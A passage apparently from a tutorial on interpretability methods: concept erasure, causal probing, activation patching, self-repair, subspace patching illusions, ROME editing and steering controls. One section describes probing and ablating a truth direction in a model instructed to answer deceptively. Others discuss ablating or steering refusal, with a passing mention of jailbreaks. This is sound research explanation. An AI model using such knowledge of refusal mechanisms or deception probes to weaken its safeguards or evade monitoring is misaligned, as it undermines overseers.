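where μ is the overall average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is then subtracted from x. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. A yes-or-no property costs at most one direction.

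Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left enough information for a probe to do better than always guessing the most common tag. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. A researcher who used only INLP might have reported that BERT's use of part of speech peaks in the middle of the network.

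The LEACE paper also removed part of speech from every layer of several larger models. In LLaMA 7B, doing this with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletion left it at 0.69. An older method, which does not adjust for correlations between directions, raised it to 3.24, so the choice of method more than doubled the apparent importance of part of speech. LEACE may still overstate that importance. It raised Pythia 6.9B's loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model gets by predicting from token frequencies alone. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the damage probably has another cause.

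The guarantee covers only linear probes, and the later layers of a network are not linear. In the toy network above, the average activation is already the same whether a and b match or not, so LEACE would change nothing and the network would still compare a and b. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative in one sense, because equal averages do not imply equal rankings. Suppose that along some direction, 90% of group A score 1, the other 10% score −9, and everyone in group B scores 0. Both averages are 0, but a random member of A scores higher than a random member of B 90% of the time.

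### False alarms and missed uses

Removal can also take away something that merely correlates with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property has its own separate features that predict it perfectly. Training pushes a probe's boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps widen that gap, the probe gives it some weight, even though the probe would be accurate without it.

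In an invented example with two features, profession and gender, a classifier reads only profession and outputs "doctor" when it is positive. Because the two features correlate in the data, the gender probe learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Two doctors are at (1, 3) and (1, −3). Deleting the slanted direction moves the first to (−0.8, 0.6) and the second to about (2.1, −1.6), so the classifier now labels only the second a doctor. The attempt to remove gender has lowered accuracy and made a fair classifier depend on gender, which it never used before.

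Kumar and colleagues reproduced this with real text. They trained classifiers to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, using examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so the classifiers had no reason to rely on negation. They then removed negation with INLP. Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. An evaluator using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used negation. Deleting random directions for comparison would not expose the error, because random directions rarely coincide with those the task depends on.

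If most doctors in the data are men, the average activations for men and women differ partly because of profession, and LEACE has to remove that difference too. A better formula doesn't solve this problem, so gender and profession must be uncorrelated in the data, for example with equally many men and women in each profession.

The opposite error is to miss that the model uses a property because the removal was incomplete. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from single layers and then trained new probes on later ones. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible to the model, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had apparently recovered the property from traces that a linear probe couldn't detect. An unchanged output after such a removal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

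### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues turn these two errors into two scores. *Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* measures how well it leaves other properties alone. (This is a different quantity from the selectivity of a probe, which compares real with random labels.)

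Their task was to choose the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the property to leave alone was the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "keys". They measured both with *validation probes*, trained on separate data in which the two properties were independent.

For an intervention meant to change singular into plural, completeness is

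C = 1 − δ(what the probe reports, what it should report)

where δ is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no property is just the difference between the two probabilities. If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after the edit, and the goal was 1, completeness is 0.8. For a removal, the goal is an even split between the values, and the distance is rescaled so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity is one minus the change in the probe's report on "keys", divided by the largest change possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78.

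Either score is easy to maximise alone. Doing nothing is perfectly selective, and replacing the whole activation with one from a plural sentence would be complete. Canby and colleagues therefore combine the two in their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which they call reliability. These are the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that made it most reliable:

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
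|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swaps the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger interventions generally raised completeness until selectivity began to fall. The nonlinear methods were most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

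INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, so the large difference in their completeness is surprising. Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because INLP removes the subject's number, while AlterRep swaps it. A swapped activation corresponds to a possible sentence, such as one about "boys" instead of "boy", but no English sentence has a subject with no number. The validation probes were not trained on activations without number, so their outputs for them may be unreliable. INLP may therefore be more complete than its score implies, but a researcher who relies on it can't easily tell.

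Swapping also gives a sharper prediction than removal. If BERT uses the subject's number, swapping it should make BERT choose the wrong verb, whereas removing it should only make BERT guess. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reports perfect completeness for its own new method.

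### Counting objects

Within one network, a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use and fail to decode information that it does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The network cuts each image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network reads its answer from CLS after the last of 12 layers. It counted 1 to 10 shapes with 100% accuracy.

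Huang and Chang compared an image of two objects, A and B, with the same image after deleting B. They copied the activation at A's position from the two-object image into the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes could not read the count accurately from object patches in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the patches no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers onwards, but copying that token's activation affected the answer only in the final layers.

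The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but tests with larger counts showed that the middle layers carry something less exact than a total. Copying one object's patch from an image of three objects into an image containing only that object raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8, but never to 3.

The architecture explains some of these results. After the last attention step, no information can move from the object patches to CLS, so the patches' activations cannot affect the answer and the count in them is a by-product. Copying a count into CLS at a middle layer may have failed to change the answer because later layers kept adding information from patches that still showed the original image, and this outweighed the copied count. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the earlier count was useless.

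The weak probe results in the middle layers need more caution because a better probe might read more from these patches. Huang and Chang tried only linear probes and trained them on 750 images, which is few for a probe with ten classes and 768 inputs. The copying experiment does show that these patches influence the count.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear-cut case. The researchers removed directions that separate images from text in models trained on both, then gave the models text-only tasks. They used logic tasks as controls, since these should suffer less than spatial tasks if the removed directions carry spatial information. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following spatial directions fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. In the part of another model,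 BAGEL, that interprets images, a probe on the corresponding direction was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than logic tasks. Removing 16 directions there lowered accuracy by 20 points on spatial tasks and 32 on the controls. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is mixed up with general ability, which does not mean that the model leaves it unused.

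### A truth probe taken apart

A probe's direction can affect the output even though the features closest to it contribute little. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. At layer 20, the direction had an AUROC of 0.98, and deleting it changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements. So the model uses this direction for at least some statements.

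They then used a sparse autoencoder to break activations into 16,384 features and asked which of these carried the effect. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. Another measured how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would respond to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Tiwari and colleagues deleted sets of 16 features and recorded how often the answer changed and how far the probe's own reading moved:

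| Features deleted | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Best at reproducing the probe's reading | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest in the sensitivity ranking | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Deleting the closest features moved the probe's reading three times as far as deleting the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the amount removed doesn't explain why fewer answers changed.

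Alignment is misleading because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its activation times its alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing if its activation is 0, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes 2. Tiwari and colleagues took both into account when they chose the set in the first row by fitting the probe's reading. They did not look at the model's answers to choose it, yet deleting it changed almost as many answers as deleting the whole direction. The result therefore doesn't fully support the title. The model did use what the probe read in this case, but it would have been a mistake to identify the responsible features from the probe's weights alone.

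The sensitivity ranking uses the same answers that the deletions change, so some of the advantage of features high in both rankings might be overfitting. On statements held out from the ranking, the advantage was smaller but remained. Deleting these features changed 12.2% of answers, against 8.5% for features ranked highly only by the probe and 1.0% for random ones. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and it doesn't identify a mechanism for deception. In a test on 800 statements, deleting the features made the model say "False" more often but didn't make it answer honestly. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

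### Othello-GPT

The best-known report of tests for both decodability and use is *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and capture the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves almost without error.

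Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. At best, probes with a hidden layer were wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with about 25% on the random network. These probes could decode the board, but the network might still have been predicting moves without using that information.

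To test this, the researchers chose a square with, say, a black disc and adjusted the network's activation step by step until the probe read the disc as white. They repeated the edit at later layers as the network continued its computation. If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Judged by that board, the network made about 2.7 errors per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit also worked for boards that no real game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling positions from training.

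This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because changing one disc should produce a particular new list of moves, whereas removing information should make the network worse in some unspecified way. The low error count also suggests that the edit was complete and selective, since accidentally changing nearby squares would often have made the list wrong.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the hidden layer in the probe was unnecessary. They labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes then read the board very accurately, and adding a vector along a probe's direction was enough to edit the model's representation of the board. The colour labels had created the same problem as in the toy network at the start of this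 section. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whether that player is black, and a linear probe cannot compute that combination. The apparent evidence for a nonlinear representation came from probing for colour instead of ownership.

These experiments support the claim that Othello-GPT has a board state and uses it to choose legal moves. The term "world model" also suggests that the network updates the board by something like the rules of Othello, and that it could use the same board for other questions, such as who is winning. The edit doesn't test either claim. A network could work out each square from many unrelated shortcuts, such as "if someone played here early and nobody has played next to it, the disc is probably mine", and the edit would succeed just as well, because it overwrites the result regardless of what produced it. To test the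 update rule, a researcher would have to intervene on the earlier steps that compute the board and check whether the discs flip as the rules require.

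## What does an ablation or a patch show?

To test whether a model uses a component, a researcher can remove the component's output and see how the model's behavior changes. Removing the output always means replacing it with another vector, because the later layers still take a vector as input in that place. The measured effect therefore depends on the replacement as well as on what the component was doing.

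### Zeros, averages and borrowed activations

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros. Suppose a component outputs about 10 for any text, and a later layer subtracts 10 from it. The component carries no information about the text, but zeroing its output changes the later layer's result from about 0 to −10, which could ruin the model's answer.

*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset, which would leave the 10 in place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. But the average can also be a value the component never outputs. If a component outputs +1 for questions and −1 for statements, and the two are equally common, its average is 0.

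*Resample ablation* replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. The network does produce the inserted vector, but the combination of that vector with the other activations can still be new. If the vector comes from an English prompt and the other activations come from a French one, the later layers receive a mixture that no single text would produce.

Performance may drop after an ablation either because the model lost information it needed or because the ablation produced activations unlike any the model had in training.

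In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found signs of the second problem in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" with "Mary". In the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described for this task in 2022, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, and *name mover* heads in later layers then copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

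Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt either by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which gives an ordinary sentence with the opposite answer, or by adding random noise to the vector for the second "John". They restored the clean values of the heads in layers 7 and 8. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this brought the model's preference for the right name back to 1.04 after the swap, but only to 0.49 after the noise. The restored values were the same both times, so the noise had probably disturbed other parts of the computation too. Under some measures, noise also made a head in the first layer look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and recommend swapping words where possible.

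### Which way to patch

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt, and that choice determines what the experiment can find. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in" to find components that deal with the landmark, or from an Italian translation to find those that deal with the language. Patching doesn't detect components that do the same thing in both prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", for example, it will miss the components that determine that the answer should be a country.

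The choice of which words to corrupt can hide important parts of a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every variant of patching found all three.

The direction of a patch also affects what it shows. Patching uses a *clean* prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a *corrupted* prompt, which doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (*noising*) tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain it.

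Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that restoring a component and disrupting it can give different results. Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. If the behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still off, but disrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If the behaviour needs either A or B, restoring A alone is enough, but disrupting A alone does nothing because B is still on. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both components.

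A successful denoising patch also doesn't show that the patched component does most of the computation. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, but that activation already includes the information the head copied. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always restores the output, regardless of where the model computed it.

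### A worked example

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, then converts these scores into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. In this invented example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in".

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference |
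|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with head H's clean activation | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Clean, with head H's corrupted activation | 11.7 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Corrupted, with head J's clean activation | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect of a denoising patch like this:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

For head H, this is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closes half of the gap between the runs. Patching in the other direction reduces the preference for "Paris" by only (4 − 3.4)/6 = 0.1 of that gap, presumably because other components supply much the same information as H. A report that gave only the first number would make H look much more important than one that gave only the second.

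Head J has an effect of 2/6 = 0.33, but its patch only lowered the logit of "Rome" and didn't raise the logit of "Paris". J may carry evidence against Rome, or the patch may have damaged the run, which would tend to lower the logit of whichever answer was ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the separate logits as well as their difference.

They still prefer logit differences to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Using probability, they missed one of the two heads known to make that name less likely, but they found both using the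 logit difference.

### What "necessary" means

Many researchers call a component necessary if removing or disrupting it damages the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use the word this way for noising patches, and so does *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. Necessity in this sense is an experimental result for a particular replacement and set of prompts.

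Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which is harder to establish. In their sense, a component was necessary for a model's refusal of a request if the model would not have refused without it. Showing this, as with any counterfactual claim, requires a causal model of what else would have changed.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but only 60 after a researcher replaces a component's output with its average. The component is necessary in the experimental sense, since removing it reduced refusals. But the model still refused at least 50 of the requests it had refused before, so the component wasn't needed for those, at least under this ablation. A different replacement might change how many requests the model refuses, and which ones.

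The experimental sense of "necessary" is more useful for reading most papers because it matches their measurements. But "head 9 is necessary for refusal" sounds as if refusal were impossible without head 9, and few experiments come close to showing that.

### When later layers compensate

A small effect from ablating a component doesn't show that the component was idle. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups.

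GPT-2 Small has *backup name movers*, which do little until a researcher ablates an ordinary name mover, and then replace part of its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in the Hydra experiments was about 70%. With that much compensation, removing a component that normally adds 2 to the logit of the right answer would lower that logit by only 0.6. A drop of that size is usually still visible, but it makes the component look less important than one that adds 1 and has no backup.

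Some compensation needs no backup component, because transformers rescale the residual stream before they compute the logits, roughly by dividing it by its length. For example, the residual stream might be the vector (6, 8), where the first number favours the right answer and an attention head contributed 3 of the 6. Its length is 10, so the first number becomes 0.6. Without the head, the vector is (3, 8) and its length is about 8.5, so the first number becomes 0.35. It would have been 0.3 if the length had stayed at 10, so the rescaling made up for about a sixth of the loss.

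*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair in several model families after single attention heads were removed. The repair was incomplete and varied between prompts, sometimes overshooting. Overshooting could make a helpful head look harmful, because removing it would improve the answer.

A researcher who suspects self-repair can measure the component's *direct effect* by removing its contribution to the output while holding every later component at its value from the normal run. In the earlier example, the direct effect would be the full 2 points. The researcher can also ablate the component and its suspected backups together. If this does far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately, each probably compensates when another is removed.

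### A patch through a dormant pathway

Self-repair makes components look less important than they are. Patching can make a component look important when the model doesn't use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens when a researcher patches one direction of an activation instead of the whole vector.

To patch along a direction v of length 1 from run A into run B, the researcher changes B's activation to

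h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

This gives B the same value as A along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network. For an input x, it computes three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third carries x to the output.

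On input 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and on input 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the second run. Patching along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the first two numbers, gives the same output. The runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second patch works as well as the first, although neither of the numbers it changes normally affects the output. It works because the ignored first number differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the dormant second number, which can affect the output.

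MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 intermediate values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the intermediate vector have no effect on anything later, though the values along them can still differ between prompts.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the sentences about Mary and John. They chose the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the heads that use this signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. To find the direction, Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and tried to make the model choose the wrong name. A 100% loss of logit difference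 means that the two names have equal logits on average.

| What they patched | Loss of logit difference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
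| The same, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

If the MLP passed on the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should have shifted the model's preference at least somewhat as intended. Instead, the model became slightly more confident in the right name. The evidence for the direction in the residual stream is much stronger, because the direction works almost as well without the unreadable part, and patching the whole stream also works almost as well.

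The MLP could contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and the patch could disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they have good evidence against it. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that changed the output, and its effect was even stronger. Random weights have learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in a layer doesn't show that the layer has learned anything about them.

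### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had helped to develop. They accept the geometry but object to calling the result an illusion. They argue that inputs determine how activations vary, and that there is no reason to expect this variation to be confined to the dimensions that the next step uses.

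They also argue that the test of removing the unreadable part rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the direction of the third number is (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is good. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the second part alone changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the good direction seems to fail the test.

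But Wu and colleagues left the second part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the output changes to 5 and the good direction passes, but so does the misleading one. The tiny network's single output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so once we remove the part that doesn't affect the output, every direction that does affect it becomes the same direction. Without rescaling, the test is no better, because the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the good one only 20%. The tiny network therefore illustrates the problem well, but the test can't detect it there.

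Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The patch in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without mattering much, for example by reducing a probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. But the actual logit difference was much larger than in that example. It averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the patch removed 46.7% of it, leaving odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters because several components usually contribute to the same task, and three such shifts would change the answer.

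Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on recalling facts. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences used new names and templates.

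The two groups agree about the claim that matters most to a reader of such a study. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and could change about 70% of answers through the residual stream after layer 8, but only about 4% through the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers send to later ones at a given position must pass through it. They also recommend testing any direction by more than its effect on the output.

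### Where does a model store a fact?

Researchers sometimes try to confirm a claim about location by editing the model there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the best-known case, examines where GPT models store facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its first method, *causal tracing*, adds noise to the vectors for the subject's name and then restores clean activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. The strongest effects came from MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

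The second method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a fact by editing one MLP. Let W be the matrix that produces the MLP's output. ROME replaces it with

W′ = W + abᵀ

The method chooses the vectors a and b so that W′k = v, where k is the MLP's usual intermediate activation for the subject and v is an output that makes the model give the new answer. Of the edits that achieve this, it picks one that changes the MLP's other outputs as little as possible. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject. In the middle layers, they carried over best to other wordings and changed the model's answers about other facts the least. The paper presents these results as confirmation that the MLPs it had traced store the facts.

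The location is less certain than this agreement suggests. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL, and the peak near layer 16 was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. The original method also restored several neighbouring layers at once. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects Zhang and Nanda got from restoring the same layers one at a time. Even the importance of the subject's last token depends on the metric. With noise, it had 1.74 times the effect of the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

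Successful editing isn't an independent check on tracing either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that ROME can also change facts by editing layers where tracing indicates they aren't stored. It argues that a successful edit at a location suggested by tracing doesn't show that stronger tracing effects correlate with better edits, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other location would work better. Tracing effects and edit success could both be highest in the middle layers on average, even if tracing a particular fact didn't help predict where to edit it.

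Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction of the MLP's activation, and measured success with a *rewrite score*:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, their changes closely matched ROME's. But when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output normally ignores, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by opening a new pathway, whether or not the fact was stored in that layer. This is no objection to ROME as a way to change a model's answers, since an edit is supposed to change the model. It only means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was.

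### What steering can show

A steering effect also doesn't show what the steered part of the model represents. In the tiny network above, adding 2 to the second number always raises the output by 4. The researcher can set the output to any value by changing the amount added, although the second number is 0 for every input and represents nothing. In a real language model, adding a vector near the last layer could raise the logit of "Sorry". The model would start many answers with an apology and might go on to refuse, but this wouldn't show that the vector represents harm, or even refusal.

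According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention on refusal supports the claim that changing the targeted activation changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

Even the claim that a vector controls a behavior needs control experiments. The invented results below are for a steering vector that is supposed to cause refusal and for random vectors of the same length.

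| Strength | Refusals with steering vector (%) | Refusals with random vectors (%) | Correct answers to easy maths questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 5 | 70 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 69 |
| 2 | 65 | 7 | 64 |
| 4 | 90 | 25 | 31 |

**Random vectors** of the same length as the steering vector show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. The lengths need to match because a longer vector usually has a larger effect. At strength 2, random vectors barely change the refusal rate, so the steering vector's direction matters. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because most random directions don't correspond to anything the model uses. A harder test uses differences between average activations on unrelated sets of prompts, such as questions about cooking and questions about sport, rescaled to the same length.

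The *dose curve* shows how the effect changes with strength. Here, refusals rise steadily, and a negative strength lowers them, which is consistent with a vector that controls refusal. If refusals had stayed at 5% until strength 4 and then jumped to 90%, the vector might have broken the model. A researcher who reports only the best strength hides which pattern occurred and may overstate the effect on new prompts.

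*Off-target measures* show what else changed. At strength 4, the model gets only 31% of the maths questions right, and even random vectors make it refuse a quarter of the time, so the 90% result is poor evidence of specific control. At strength 2, its maths score drops by 6 points. The right measures depend on the claim. For a claim about refusal, the researcher should also test harmless requests, because a vector that makes the model refuse everything doesn't specifically control refusal of harmful ones.

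A vector that passes all of these tests gives the researcher reliable control over refusal, at certain strengths and on certain prompts. To show that the model itself uses the direction, the researcher needs to know how activations vary along it without steering. Suppose ordinary harmful and harmless requests differ by 3 units along the direction, and refusals increase only when the researcher adds 20. Adding that much pushes the model far outside its normal range, and the effect may depend on a pathway that ordinary prompts never activate. A better test would be to patch in values along the direction from real prompts, and to remove the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

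## Does the component do what its name says?

Researchers often name a component after the job they think it does, as in "addition head" or "deception feature". Such a name implies that the component does that particular job, not only that it matters. If a head makes the model add, moving its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model more likely to add.

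A component can pass three common tests without doing what its name says. Suppose a head H is named for choosing between addition and subtraction, but it actually copies a summary of every question about numbers, including its wording and digits, to the end of the prompt. Removing H ruins the model's arithmetic. A probe on H can tell addition from subtraction, because the wording differs. Putting H's activation back repairs the damage, because it undoes the removal. H passes all three tests, but it does the same thing for every question about numbers and doesn't choose the operation.

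In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran these three tests on attention heads and added a fourth, which moves a head's activation into a prompt that requires a different computation.

### Four tests

The study covers three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) and five families of short questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Each family has 25 questions and includes opposite computations, such as addition and subtraction. A model paired with a family is a *cell*, so there are 15 cells. Factual questions, such as what a country's capital is, serve as a comparison and add one cell per model, for a total of 18.

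To test *necessity*, Quirke set a head's output to zero at every token and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. Heads ranked higher if zeroing them damaged one family much more than any other. In 13 of the 18 cells, removing the top five heads damaged mainly the intended family.

For *decodability*, simple probes identified a question's family from the top five heads with 76 to 93% accuracy. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so this result doesn't distinguish the selected heads from others in those layers.

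To measure *repair*, Quirke removed a head and then restored its normal activation, either only while the model processed the prompt or only while it produced the answer. The score is the share of the damage that the restoration undoes. Restoring the activation everywhere would score 1 whatever the head does, so the test mainly shows when the model needs the head.

To test *transfer*, Quirke copied a head's activation from a source prompt into a target prompt with the same template but a different computation. A transfer counts as successful only if it beats several controls and changes which answer the model ranks first.

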